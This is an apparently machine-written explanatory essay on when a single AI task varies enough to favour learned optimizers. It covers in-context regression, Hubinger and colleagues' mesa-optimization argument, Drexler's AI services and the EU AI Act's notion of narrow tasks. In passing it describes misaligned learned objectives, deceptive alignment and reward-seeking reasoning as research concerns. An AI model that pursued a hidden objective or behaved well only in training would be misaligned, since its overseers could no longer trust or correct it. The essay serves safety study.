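# Is a task narrow if its instances vary enormously? Instance variation, task diversity and learned optimizers

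## Two ways a training distribution can vary

People usually call an AI system narrow when it does one job, such as recognizing speech, playing chess or translating text. The label doesn't specify how much the cases of that job differ. A single rule covers every case in some jobs, while others require the system to work out a new solution for each case. AI safety researchers care about this difference because it may affect what kind of procedure the system learns in training.

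*The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes a standard collection for training a network to classify photographs. The collection contains 60,000 small colour pictures, each with one of ten non-overlapping labels, such as cat, ship or truck. The network receives each picture as 3,072 numbers and returns one of the ten labels. The pictures differ in almost every number, but one rule for telling cats from trucks works for all of them, and the network can learn that rule once, during training.

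Suppose a network fits lines. It receives a few points and the horizontal position of one more, and must output that point's height. If the points are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the line through them rises by 3 per horizontal unit, so the answer at position 5 is 15. If the next input contains the points (1, −2) and (2, −4), the answer at position 5 is −10.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, built a larger version of this system. Each input $x$ was a list of 20 numbers, and each output was a weighted sum of them, $y = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of 20 weights. For every training case, they drew a new $w$ and new inputs at random, computed the outputs, and trained the network to predict each output from its input and the preceding pairs, without giving it $w$.

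The right label for a photograph doesn't depend on the pictures that came before it, whereas the right answer for position 5 is determined only by the points that accompany it. Both networks compute a fixed function, the sorter from pixels to labels and the line fitter from a whole list of points to a number. But the function the line fitter has to compute is itself a method of learning from data, called linear regression.

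The line fitter must compute its answers from the points it receives, because picking the closest line stored during training would leave much larger errors than Garg and colleagues measured. Training ran through 32 million random weight vectors, and the best match among them would still leave an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 40 example pairs in its input, the trained network had an error below 0.001. It did about as well after training on only 10,000 different vectors, where the best stored match would leave an error of about 0.5. The network comes close to least squares, the best possible method here. Least squares needs only 20 pairs to find the 20 unknown weights exactly, and the network's error at 20 pairs was 0.02.

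### Tasks and instances

A *task* is what designers say they are training or using a system to do, such as labeling photographs, fitting lines or translating text. An *instance* is one case of a task, such as one photograph, one set of points or one sentence. The *training distribution* is the source from which training draws its instances, including how often each kind appears. Garg and colleagues could specify theirs exactly because they drew every component of $w$ and $x$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Nobody can do that for photographs, so 50,000 training pictures stand in for a much larger population of possible pictures, and the remaining 10,000 are used for testing.

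Such a distribution can vary in two ways. It can have *task diversity*, meaning that it contains many different tasks, as when developers train one network to translate, play chess and write code. It can also have *instance variation*, meaning that the instances of one task differ from each other. The differences that matter most here are in the solutions the instances require. By that measure, the photographs vary little and the lines vary a great deal, although each network has only one task. A distribution can also have high task diversity but little instance variation. For example, a network might learn a hundred separate labelling schemes that each need only one rule.

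The research literature does not distinguish between these terms. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) counts every hidden vector $w$ as a separate task, so the "task diversity" in its title is the number of different vectors in the training data. By the designers' description, the network has one job, predicting outputs from example points, and each $w$ with the points generated from it makes up one *regression problem*. A reader who took the title literally would expect networks with many jobs.

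### Learning in the weights and learning from the input

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that training sets. (They are distinct from the 20 hidden weights in $w$, which belong to the data.) The line fitter had 9.5 million of them. At each training step a program compares the network's answers with the right ones and computes a score for the errors, the *loss*. It then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

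$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. This procedure is called *gradient descent*. Garg and colleagues ran 500,000 such updates, each on 64 random sets of points. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training process the *base optimizer*, because it searches through possible settings of the weights for ones that score well.

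Once training ends, the line fitter's weights stay fixed, but it still adapts to each new set of points in a single pass of the input through the network. Adapting to examples in the input without changing the weights is called *in-context learning*. Researchers first drew attention to it in language models, which can read a short list of French words with their English translations and correctly translate the next word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the examples as temporary training data and the pass through the network as a learning procedure. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) similarly describes a shift from slow, often compute-intensive weight updates to fast computation inside the network.

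The line fitter and today's large language models are both *transformers*. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention operation compares the vectors and moves relevant information between them. A small conventional neural network then transforms the result.

In-context learning is a behaviour that more than one mechanism can produce. Gibson and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Some networks identified which process had generated a sequence and retrieved the probabilities they had stored for it. Others estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself. Both kinds adapt to their input, but it is hard to call the retrieving kind an optimizer.

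### Learned optimizers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because it runs no search, even though somebody searched through possible designs to make it keep water in a bottle. They say much the same of image classifiers, since training optimizes the network for low error but the network generally doesn't optimize anything itself. A planning program does qualify, because it compares possible plans and picks a good one.

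If gradient descent produces a network that runs its own search, both the training process and the network are optimizers, and the network is a *learned optimizer*. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for such a network, from the Greek for "below". They warn that the term refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent that has formed inside it.

The line fitter might be an optimizer. Textbooks usually state regression as a search for the vector $\hat{w}$ that minimizes the sum of squared errors $\sum_i (y_i - \hat{w} \cdot x_i)^2$. A network that improved a guess at $\hat{w}$ from layer to layer would fit the definition fairly well, and *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports evidence of something like this in transformers trained on simple regression. But least squares also has a direct formula that requires no search, so good answers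 alone cannot show that a network is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, so even examining the network's internals may not settle the question.

Learned optimizers could be a safety problem because nobody specifies the *learned objective*, the objective that the network's own search uses. Programmers specify only the *training objective*, the score by which gradient descent selects weights. Training favours a network whose learned objective leads to good scores on the training distribution, and many different objectives may do that equally well.

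Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the point with a maze. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and in every training maze the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward during training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two objectives call for different behaviour, and the agent may reliably head for the red objects. A crude habit of moving toward red would also fail here, so the mistake is not unique to optimizers. However, an optimizer can find its way to the wrong goal through mazes unlike any in its training.

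They see two dangers in this. A network may run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, and so take extreme actions outside its job. Or the programmers may be happy for it to search, but the search may have the wrong objective. They are particularly concerned with optimizers whose objectives and procedures carry over to the real world. This qualification matters for the line fitter because, if it runs a search, the search ranges over 20 numbers and its objective concerns the points in the input.

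### Services for single tasks

How much a single task can vary also bears on a proposal for building advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against picturing advanced AI as one agent with goals of its own. He proposed that developers could instead build many *AI services*, systems that each deliver a bounded result for a specified task, as systems for image recognition, internet search and translation already do. Translation is his main example of a service that could reach superhuman quality and stay safe. One service would develop new services, so the collection could come to cover practically any task that people want done, without any single agent having to cover them all.

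Hubinger and colleagues took up Drexler's idea and suggested that restricting the tasks on which developers train each system might make learned optimizers less likely. Drexler also listed the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour among the subjects that need more study. He continues to defend the services view in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a January 2026 essay, where he points to the spread of systems with many components and of workflows that organize AI around bounded tasks. In the essay's notes, he still counts deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training but has learned a different objective, among the real risks.

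*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes a network more likely to come to reason about how to obtain reward. In the model, even a tendency that starts out very rare can dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. This is a mathematical argument, not a measurement of real systems.

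The suggestion to restrict tasks works best if a restricted task is also uniform, but the line fitter has a very restricted task and every instance still needs a different solution. Whether restriction helps therefore depends on which kind of variation leads training to produce learned optimizers. If it is task diversity, dividing AI into single-task services should help. If instance variation is enough, a single-task service may still contain an optimizer, and the number of tasks is a poor guide to the risk. It then matters whether that optimizer is the worrying kind, which chooses actions for their effects on the world, or something closer to a built-in regression routine.

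## What "narrow" can mean: inputs, outputs or required solutions

Most people would call the line fitter narrow because it does only one job, predicting a number from example points. If "narrow" means that one stored solution covers every case, the line fitter is far from narrow. Writers on narrow AI rarely say which meaning they intend, and they could also mean that a system accepts few inputs or produces only one kind of output.

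### Inputs and outputs

The simplest measure of a task's breadth is the number of different inputs it can have. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions that can arise in play, while chess has roughly $5 \times 10^{44}$. These numbers are easier to compare in bits, as base-2 logarithms, which are about 12 for tic-tac-toe and 148 for chess.

A plain count gives a freak case the same weight as an everyday one. *Entropy* corrects for this by using the probability $p(x)$ of each input:

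$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

If a million inputs are equally likely, their entropy is about 20 bits. If one of them turns up 99% of the time and the rest share the remaining 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.3 bits, and the system does the same job almost every time.

But inputs can vary a great deal without making the task harder. The *parity* of a string of bits is 0 if the string contains an even number of 1s, and 1 if it contains an odd number. There are about $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits, so a system that receives them at random will practically never see the same one twice. This task is far broader than chess if breadth means the number of possible inputs, yet a program can do it with a single bit of memory, which it flips whenever it reads a 1.

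A task can also have small inputs but require a large solution. Suppose somebody tosses a coin 1,024 times, and a system has to report the result of any toss given its number. The input is only 10 bits, less than for tic-tac-toe. But the results follow no pattern, so the system almost certainly has to store about 1,024 bits of answers.

A task can also be called narrow because of the form of its output. Programmers summarize a function by its *type signature*, the kinds of input it takes and output it returns. Drexler describes a translation system this way, as a function from strings (any sequences of characters) to strings. The photograph sorter returns one of ten labels, so each answer carries at most 3.3 bits of information. Such a tight limit has some safety value because it leaves the system very few ways to affect anything.

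The signature "string to string" rules out almost nothing. It fits a chess program that reads a position and writes a move in standard notation, and it also fits a chatbot that writes both legal briefs and computer code. Besides giving this signature, Drexler calls translation bounded and *episodic*, meaning that each text is a separate job that ends when the system delivers the translation. He also notes that developers never formally specify what translating is. The training data, the objective and the limits on computing resources define it implicitly. If so, a translator stays narrow because of how its developers trained it, which the signature doesn't show.

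### Required solutions

There are two ways to measure how much the required solutions vary, and they give surprisingly different results.

One is to count stored solutions. Choose a class of fixed rules, and ask how many of them a system would have to store so that nearly every instance has one that works well enough. For the line fitter, a natural choice of rule is a weight vector, since a weight vector turns any new input into an answer. Garg and colleagues' network had an average error below 0.001. By a standard bound from information theory, a list of $N$ stored vectors with $d$ weights each can reach an average error of $D$ only if

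$$N \geq \left(\frac{1}{D}\right)^{d/2} = 1000^{10} = 10^{30}$$

For the photographs, a natural choice is a rule that goes from pixels to a label, and then one is enough.

The number of rules a task needs depends heavily on which rules are allowed. "Apply least squares to the points in the input" is also a fixed rule, and if it is allowed, line fitting needs only one rule as well. If every possible program is allowed, any task that a computer can do needs only one rule. If only constant answers are allowed, sorting photographs takes ten rules and parity takes two. So anyone who claims that instances need different solutions is assuming something about what a stored solution looks like. Hubinger and colleagues, who use a similar count in their model of when optimizers arise, concede that theirs is somewhat vague. One environment might keep the same broad layout and vary at random in its details,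 while another contains two quite different kinds of case with little variation inside each. It is unclear which has more instances. They suggest holding every level of variation fixed except one.

The other way is to take the length of the shortest program that does the whole job adequately, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Nobody can calculate it in general, but any working program gives an upper limit. The definition also needs a limit on running time, because a very short program could play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation, but it would take far too long to finish. Programmers have written strong chess programs in a few kilobytes by having them look only a limited distance ahead.

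By this measure, regression is tiny because least squares takes only a few lines of code, even though a list of solutions would need $10^{30}$ entries. The photograph task is much larger. One rule covers every photograph, but nobody knows how to write that rule briefly, and networks that apply it well typically use hundreds of thousands of weights or more.

Even a task that looks as narrow as possible, solving a single fixed maze, may have a general maze solver as its shortest program. One stored path solves the maze, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the maze is long enough, a list of its turns takes up more space than a program that can find a way through any maze.

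### The same jobs on every measure

The table compares eight jobs. The input sizes are upper limits. Real photographs, for instance, contain far less than 24,576 bits of information because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The mazes are grids of 20 by 20 cells with 760 possible wall positions. The regression input has 40 example pairs and one further point.

| Job | Input | Output | Stored solutions needed | Short program known? | Named tasks |
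|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 12 bits | One of nine squares | A few rules | Yes | 1 |
| One fixed maze | 0 bits | A path | One path | Yes | 1 |
| Any maze | 760 bits | A path | A vast number of paths | Yes | 1 |
| Chess | 148 bits | A move | A vast number of plans | Yes, for strong play | 1 |
| Ten-label photograph sorting | 24,576 bits | One of ten labels | One rule | No | 1 |
| In-context regression | 860 numbers | A number | At least $10^{30}$ weight vectors | Yes | 1, or one per weight vector |
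| Translation | Text of any length | Text of any length | A vast number of renderings, with many shared parts | No | 1, or one per language pair |
| Parity of 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | One bit | One rule | Yes | 1 |

Only tic-tac-toe and the fixed maze are narrow on every measure. Chess has a smaller input than parity but needs far more stored solutions. Photograph sorting has a huge input, a tiny output and one long rule. If we measure narrowness by the number of named tasks, all eight are equally narrow, unless we split regression or translation into several tasks.

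For mazes, chess and regression, a list of solutions would be impossibly long, but a short program can work out each solution when it is needed. These are the tasks where a network would save the most by learning a procedure instead of storing answers. Translation fits less well because, although its solutions are also far too many to list, nobody has a short program that produces them.

### Turning many tasks into one

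Counting tasks has a deeper problem, which is that anybody can change the count by changing the description. Take any collection of tasks, and let $f_i(x)$ be the right answer to input $x$ in task number $i$. Now put the task number into the input and define

$$F(i, x) = f_i(x)$$

$F$ is one function, and computing it is one task: doing whatever the label specifies. The label can be a written description instead of a number, such as the instruction a chatbot user types as part of the input. The chatbot's developers could reasonably say that it has thousands of tasks, or only the task of following written instructions.

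Researchers do this routinely, in both directions. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or pushing a puck, and describes them as 50 distinct tasks. One of its evaluations uses 50 arrangements of objects and goals for each job, which the paper counts as 2,500 tasks. It also formally defines a task as a combination of a reward function, a starting position for the object and a target position. Positions vary continuously, so by that definition there are infinitely many tasks. Yet each network trained on the whole set computes a single function, just like $F$, because it receives a code for the current job along with its observations. Machine translation raises the same difficulty. Drexler mentions a Google system that translated in both directions between 12 pairs of languages, with no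 more parameters than a system for one pair. Its work could count as one task, 12 or 24.

Calling a varied training distribution one task also doesn't change the network that training produces, because the name doesn't enter the loss. A rule that each AI service should have only one task would therefore do nothing about learned optimizers unless it also limited what one task can include.

Counting required solutions avoids this problem because, once the class of stored rules is fixed, a merged collection of tasks needs the same rules whether people call it one task or fifty.

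However, adding a description to the input can change the task itself by removing part of the work. Meta-World includes one test in which the network receives the position of the goal, and another in which it must find the goal by trial and error. If the line fitter's input included the hidden weights, the network would only have to multiply and add, and would not need to learn regression. The learned procedure therefore depends on whether the input identifies the case or the network has to infer it.

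### Are some descriptions more natural than others?

An obvious reply is that some ways of counting tasks are clearly better than others. Opening a window and pushing a puck seem to be two tasks, while pushing a puck left and pushing it right seem to be one.

Meta-World makes a version of this distinction between *parametric* and *non-parametric* variation. Parametric variation is a change in a few continuous quantities, such as the position of a puck. Non-parametric variation is a difference in kind, such as the difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) gives another example using a simulated cheetah. Running at different speeds is parametric variation within one family of tasks, while running at a set speed and running to a set place belong to different families.

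The distinction predicts how hard learning will be, at least for the methods tried so far. The best method Yu and colleagues tested succeeded 68% of the time when it learned ten of the robot jobs together, but only 39% of the time when it learned all 50. They also tested *meta-learning*, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly. One such method succeeded 87% of the time on the ten jobs it trained on and 36% of the time on five new jobs. *Meta-World+* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, still finds that meta-learning methods handle new positions in one job better than new jobs.

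It is much less clear that the line lies in the tasks themselves. *Graceful task adaptation with a bi-hemispheric RL agent* (2024) sorts Meta-World's tasks by how new they are to a trained system, with a middle tier for cases such as a familiar task with a wall added. The wall could be treated as a difference in kind or, just as well, as a parameter, with a height of zero when there is no wall. Yu and colleagues themselves observe that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look like nearly the same task, depending on where the objects are.

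*Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (2025) treats differences in kind between tasks as differences in parameters. Its method only works for tasks with parameters, so the researchers wrote a description of each Meta-World task and had a language model convert it into a list of numbers to use as the parameters. They report that these numbers captured the relevant differences between the tasks. A difference in kind may therefore just be a difference that nobody has yet found a good way to express in numbers.

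A more formal attempt to separate an environment from its settings is the *contextual Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of acting step by step. It has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$, along with the probabilities $p$ of moving between states and the rewards $r$. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a context $c$, which stays fixed while the system acts and determines the probabilities and rewards:

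$$M(c) = (S, A, p_c, r_c)$$

Their example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location and device. The site has to infer each visitor's type from their behavior.

This notation is useful, but it doesn't settle what counts as one task, because whoever builds the model decides what goes into $c$. It could be the position of a puck or a number from 1 to 50 that selects one of the robot jobs. The states and actions have to be the same in every context, but that is easy to arrange. Every job in Meta-World supplies an observation of 39 numbers, and if a job has only one object, the numbers for the second are zero. The modeler can also make $c$ part of the state, which turns the whole collection back into a single ordinary decision process.

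Even with a perfect boundary between tasks, we would know little about how much the required solutions vary, because parametric variation can be as demanding as any other kind. Solving mazes can naturally be considered a single task, and the mazes differ only in which walls are present, yet adding one wall can block the path and force a completely different route.

### Skill and generality

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) argued that judging a system's generality by the difficulty of its task confuses skill with generality. Many people judge this way, so a program that beats every human at chess seems to them less narrow than one that plays tic-tac-toe. But developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, and a system that becomes superb at chess this way may be useless for anything else.

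Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it started with and how much experience it needed. Part of the proposal is a formula for how far a system has to generalize:

$$\text{generalization difficulty} = \frac{K(\text{solution} \mid \text{training solution})}{K(\text{solution})}$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program, so the denominator is the length of the shortest program that can handle the situations the system will meet later. The numerator is how much of that program remains to be written given the shortest program that does best in training. The difficulty is about 0 if the training solution also works later, and about 1 if it doesn't help.

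For regression the difficulty is close to 0, because least squares is the best method in training and remains the best for new weight vectors from the same source. Chollet calls success on new cases from a familiar source *local generalization*, and distinguishes it from handling situations that neither the system nor its developers anticipated. The weights the line fitter must find are new to it, but its developers planned for that kind of novelty, so on Chollet's account it is narrow, however much its instances vary. This seems right as an account of generality, but it makes narrowness a poor guide to what happens inside a network, because a network could run a complete learning procedure on every input and still have no generality in Chollet's sense.

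### How European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act uses both ideas, and companies' legal duties depend on them. The Act sets strict requirements for *high-risk* systems, including many used in hiring, education and border control. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the listed uses if its provider intends it to perform "a narrow procedural task", or on one of three other grounds, such as improving work that a person has already finished. Article 3(63) defines *general-purpose* models, which carry a separate set of duties. An amendment in July 2026 left both passages unchanged but postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027.

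According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), typical narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicates. A system that handles visa applications may qualify if it scans the documents and files them under fixed headings such as identity documents and travel itineraries. It does not qualify if it marks the documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the official deciding the case.

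None of the definitions above explains that difference. The two systems receive the same inputs, each does one job, and the one that fails the test has only two possible labels, fewer than the one that passes. They differ in how much they influence a decision about a person, and the draft says that providers should read the exemption with that influence in mind. It also denies the exemption to any system that profiles individuals, however simple the profiling.

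Under the European Commission's draft, a provider can't make a system narrow just by describing it narrowly. The intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about the system, including its advertising, and a disclaimer doesn't help if the rest of the material promotes a high-risk use. Splitting up the system doesn't help either. Components that together influence a decision about someone, including linked AI agents, count as one system, and a component that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption. A hiring process assembled from many of Drexler's single-task services could therefore count as one high-risk system, even if every service in it were narrow.

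The Act does define general-purpose models by their range of tasks, requiring them to be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible and use an indirect test instead. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The second condition concerns the form of the output. The Commission justifies it by arguing that a model able to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

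The number of tasks overrides the indirect test when the two conflict. A speech transcription model trained with $10^{24}$ operations would pass the test because it generates text, but the European Commission says that such a model is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. It reaches the same conclusion about models for chess, weather and increasing image resolution. It doesn't mention translation, but a model that could only translate would presumably be excluded for the same reason. The guidelines give no rule for counting distinct tasks. One of their examples describes "playing chess or video games" as a narrow set, although a researcher who trained one network on fifty video games would probably count fifty tasks.

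Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But under either reading, how much a task's instances vary doesn't affect whether a system counts as narrow. A translator or a chess network could solve every instance by running its own search and still count as narrow, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose and capabilities, not by how they work.

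## Why variation might select for learned optimizers

Training can fix good behaviour in a network's weights in advance, or it can produce a network that works out part of the answer each time it runs. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, argues that variation favours networks that search for the answer themselves. Such a network only has to solve the instance it has received, whereas gradient descent has to find behaviour that works on every instance. Search has no advantage in tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

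They compare this with evolution, which they treat as a base optimizer. Plants follow fairly simple policies that evolution had to fit to a very wide range of conditions at once. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in the conditions they meet, and humans do this well even in places unlike those where their ancestors lived.

### Dividing the work between training and search

Hubinger and colleagues turn the argument into a toy model. They measure *optimization power* in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Picking a *policy* (a rule for choosing what to do) from the best eighth of all policies takes three bits. A reader asked in the post's comments how often gradient descent halves anything, and another comment proposed counting the halvings needed to get from all possible weight settings to those that score at least as well as the trained network. If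 one setting in a million does as well, training has applied about 20 bits. The share of such settings is very hard to estimate for a large network, so the numbers below only show how the model behaves.

Suppose an environment has $N$ instances, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training applies $P$ bits in total. If all of them go into tuning the network's behaviour on particular instances, each instance gets $P/N$. Alternatively, $f(x)$ of the bits can go into building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits whenever the network runs. The network searches afresh on every instance, so $x$ doesn't have to be divided by $N$. The best amount of search is then

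$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right], \qquad f(x) \leq P$$

Let $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so that each further bit of search costs more than the last.

| Instances $N$ | Bits per instance without search | Best $x$ | Bits per instance from tuning | Total with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 |
| 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |

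With 40 instances, building a 20-bit search takes 400 bits. Tuning with the other 600 adds 15 bits per instance, so each instance gets 35 in total, compared with 25 if all 1,000 had gone into tuning. With two instances, search adds only half a bit to the 500 that each would get from tuning alone.

One more bit of search takes about $f'(x)$ bits of training, which would otherwise have given each instance $f'(x)/N$ bits. More search is therefore worth building as long as $f'(x) < N$. For $f(x) = x^2$, the best amount of search is $N/2$ until $N$ reaches about 63, when search uses all 1,000 bits of training and $x \approx 31.6$. Above that number, all of the training still goes into search, so adding instances no longer lowers the total per instance.

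With $f(x) = x^2$, a little search takes almost no bits, which is probably unrealistic. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance, and it is hard for gradient descent to reach anything whose early stages don't help. Suppose, then, that any search takes 200 bits on top of $x^2$. The best network then contains search only if there are at least 29 instances. Regression experiments have found a threshold in the number of distinct training problems, though a fixed requirement of this kind isn't the only possible explanation.

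### What the model implies for single-task services

The formula doesn't include the number of tasks. The line fitter has one task, but its $N$ is at least $10^{30}$ if its stored solutions are weight vectors. A network that learns a hundred labelling schemes with one rule each has a hundred tasks and an $N$ of only 100.

This limits the suggestion by Hubinger and colleagues that restricting each system's tasks might make learned optimizers less likely, perhaps without making the services less competitive than a general system. They define a task as the training distribution together with the training objective, so restricting a task in their sense reduces how much its instances vary. But developers define an AI service by what it delivers, and a service that solves any maze still has an enormous $N$. $N$ also depends on how someone divides an environment into instances. A developer might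 count maze-solving as one job, but $N$ in the model should be the number of different routes.

Splitting a system into services can still reduce $N$. Suppose one network learns 50 jobs, each with 40 instances that need distinct policies, so $N$ is 2,000. With 1,000 bits of training and $f(x) = x^2$, all the training goes into a search of 31.6 bits. If developers instead train 50 networks with 1,000 bits each, $N$ is 40 for each network and the best search falls to 20 bits, but this takes 50 times as much training. If the 50 networks divide the original 1,000 bits, each gets 20 bits, and all of its training again goes into search, now of about 4.5 bits. These optimizers are much weaker, but the services depend on them completely because splitting has divided the instances and the training by the same number.

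The result changes if any search takes at least 200 bits to build. Then 20 bits are too few, and none of the 50 services contains an optimizer, although the single network would. The suggestion is therefore most likely to work when search takes a lot of training to learn and each service gets little. Commercial developers, however, have good reasons to train a valuable service heavily.

Features of a task other than variation might also matter. People often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts human behaviour may need to represent how people choose actions to reach their goals. Hubinger and colleagues think that such a network could reuse the same machinery to choose its own actions, and that this might happen wherever people produced the training data. One commenter wasn't convinced, observing that a system able to reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesize. The commenter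 thought arithmetic was a closer comparison, but even there, the machinery for reasoning about sums may differ from the machinery for doing them.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Few real tasks have instances that need completely distinct policies. Keeping the queen helps in most chess positions, and most English sentences follow the same grammar, so training on one instance usually helps with others. A commenter on the post raised this problem with the example of GPT-2, an early language model that handled many jobs with a single policy for predicting text.

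Even a little overlap makes a large difference. Suppose that a tenth of the tuning helps every instance equally and only the rest has to be divided among them. Each instance then gets

$$\left(P - f(x)\right)\left(0.1 + \frac{0.9}{N}\right) + x$$

With 1,000 instances, the best search contributes about 5 bits out of 103, whereas in the original model it contributed everything. Increasing $N$ further barely helps, since $x$ can never exceed 5. A task can therefore have a vast number of instances and still create little selection pressure for an optimizer, if good habits carry over well enough between instances.

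The model also assumes that $f$ doesn't depend on $N$, so that a search procedure for a thousand kinds of instance is no harder to build than one for two. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. A commenter called the assumption blatantly false, because efficient search usually exploits the structure of a particular problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop, but very hard in general. The reply conceded that the difficulty of building the search procedure varies with the environment, and defended only the weaker claim that this difficulty varies less than the amount of search needed.

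The argument requires the cost to grow more slowly than $N$. If it grew in proportion to $N$, say as $Nx^2$, search would add a quarter of a bit whether there were 2, 40 or 1,000 instances, so variation would not affect its value. The model therefore fits best when the solutions have nothing in common but the same method finds them all. Regression comes close to this, since knowing one weight vector doesn't help find the next, but least squares finds every one.

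How often each instance occurs also matters. In the model, training maximizes performance on the instance with the lowest total, but gradient descent normally reduces the average loss. If one of 1,000 instances makes up 99% of the training data, tuning the network for that instance alone gives an average of 990 bits, and the best search raises that average by only about a quarter of a bit. Rare instances increase $N$, but preparing the network for them barely improves its average performance.

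The amount of computation a network can do each time it runs also limits $x$. A limit of 10 bits would cut the total for 1,000 instances from 31.6 bits to 10.9, still far more than the 1 bit available without search. In an ordinary transformer, the limit comes partly from the fixed number of layers. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to be more likely in networks that can save intermediate results and return to them. Language models now routinely do this when they write out their reasoning before answering.

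### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't require varied instances. Training tends to favour simple networks, because developers sometimes penalize complexity directly, common architectures make simple functions easier to learn, and a network of limited size has no room for a long list of answers. A search procedure can take the place of such a list.

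Their example is a single long maze whose stored path takes up more space than a general solver. If the path passes 10,000 junctions, each with two ways on, storing it takes 10,000 bits, while a basic maze solver might fit in 300 bytes, or 2,400 bits. Here $N$ is 1, so the toy model gives almost no reason for search, but a strong enough preference for short programs could still lead training to the general solver. The network must receive the maze as input, because otherwise the program would have to contain a map, which would normally take more space than the path.

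This argument depends on instances having something in common, since a network can't compress random labels. The authors expect the largest effect where the details vary widely but the high-level features stay the same. In chess, one of their examples, the number of positions is huge but looking ahead helps in all of them. Overlap between instances may therefore strengthen the compression argument, even though it weakens the toy model's case for search.

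Penalizing running time has the opposite effect. Reading out the stored path takes one step per junction, while the solver may explore thousands of dead ends first. If training favours speed, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to do more of the work in advance and to produce fewer networks that search. They speculatively conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be an optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of logic gates, so a search that repeats one operation a thousand times may need a thousand copies of the gates for it. A long search may therefore need a large circuit even when a short program could describe it.

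Neural networks are limited both in how much they can store and in how many steps they can take. The comparison with evolution is less helpful here. Evolution favours compact procedures because it selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

### When search gives good answers

A commenter on the post, most likely the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, objected that search generalizes well only if a system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. The commenter thought it extremely unclear whether a learned optimizer could do all three well enough.

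The objection was partly about AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi that Hubinger and colleagues had used as evidence that hard games need search. Its programmers combined a trained network with a hand-written search and gave it the exact rules, so it could perfectly predict the result of any sequence of moves. Systems for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II didn't use this approach, and they seemed to do well with most of the optimization done in training. The commenter expected that a very large collection of heuristics could also play chess well, given enough capacity and training. A reply said that heuristics could do quite well in a varied environment, but search would do better. Researchers have since found signs of planning in networks trained only on chess or on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

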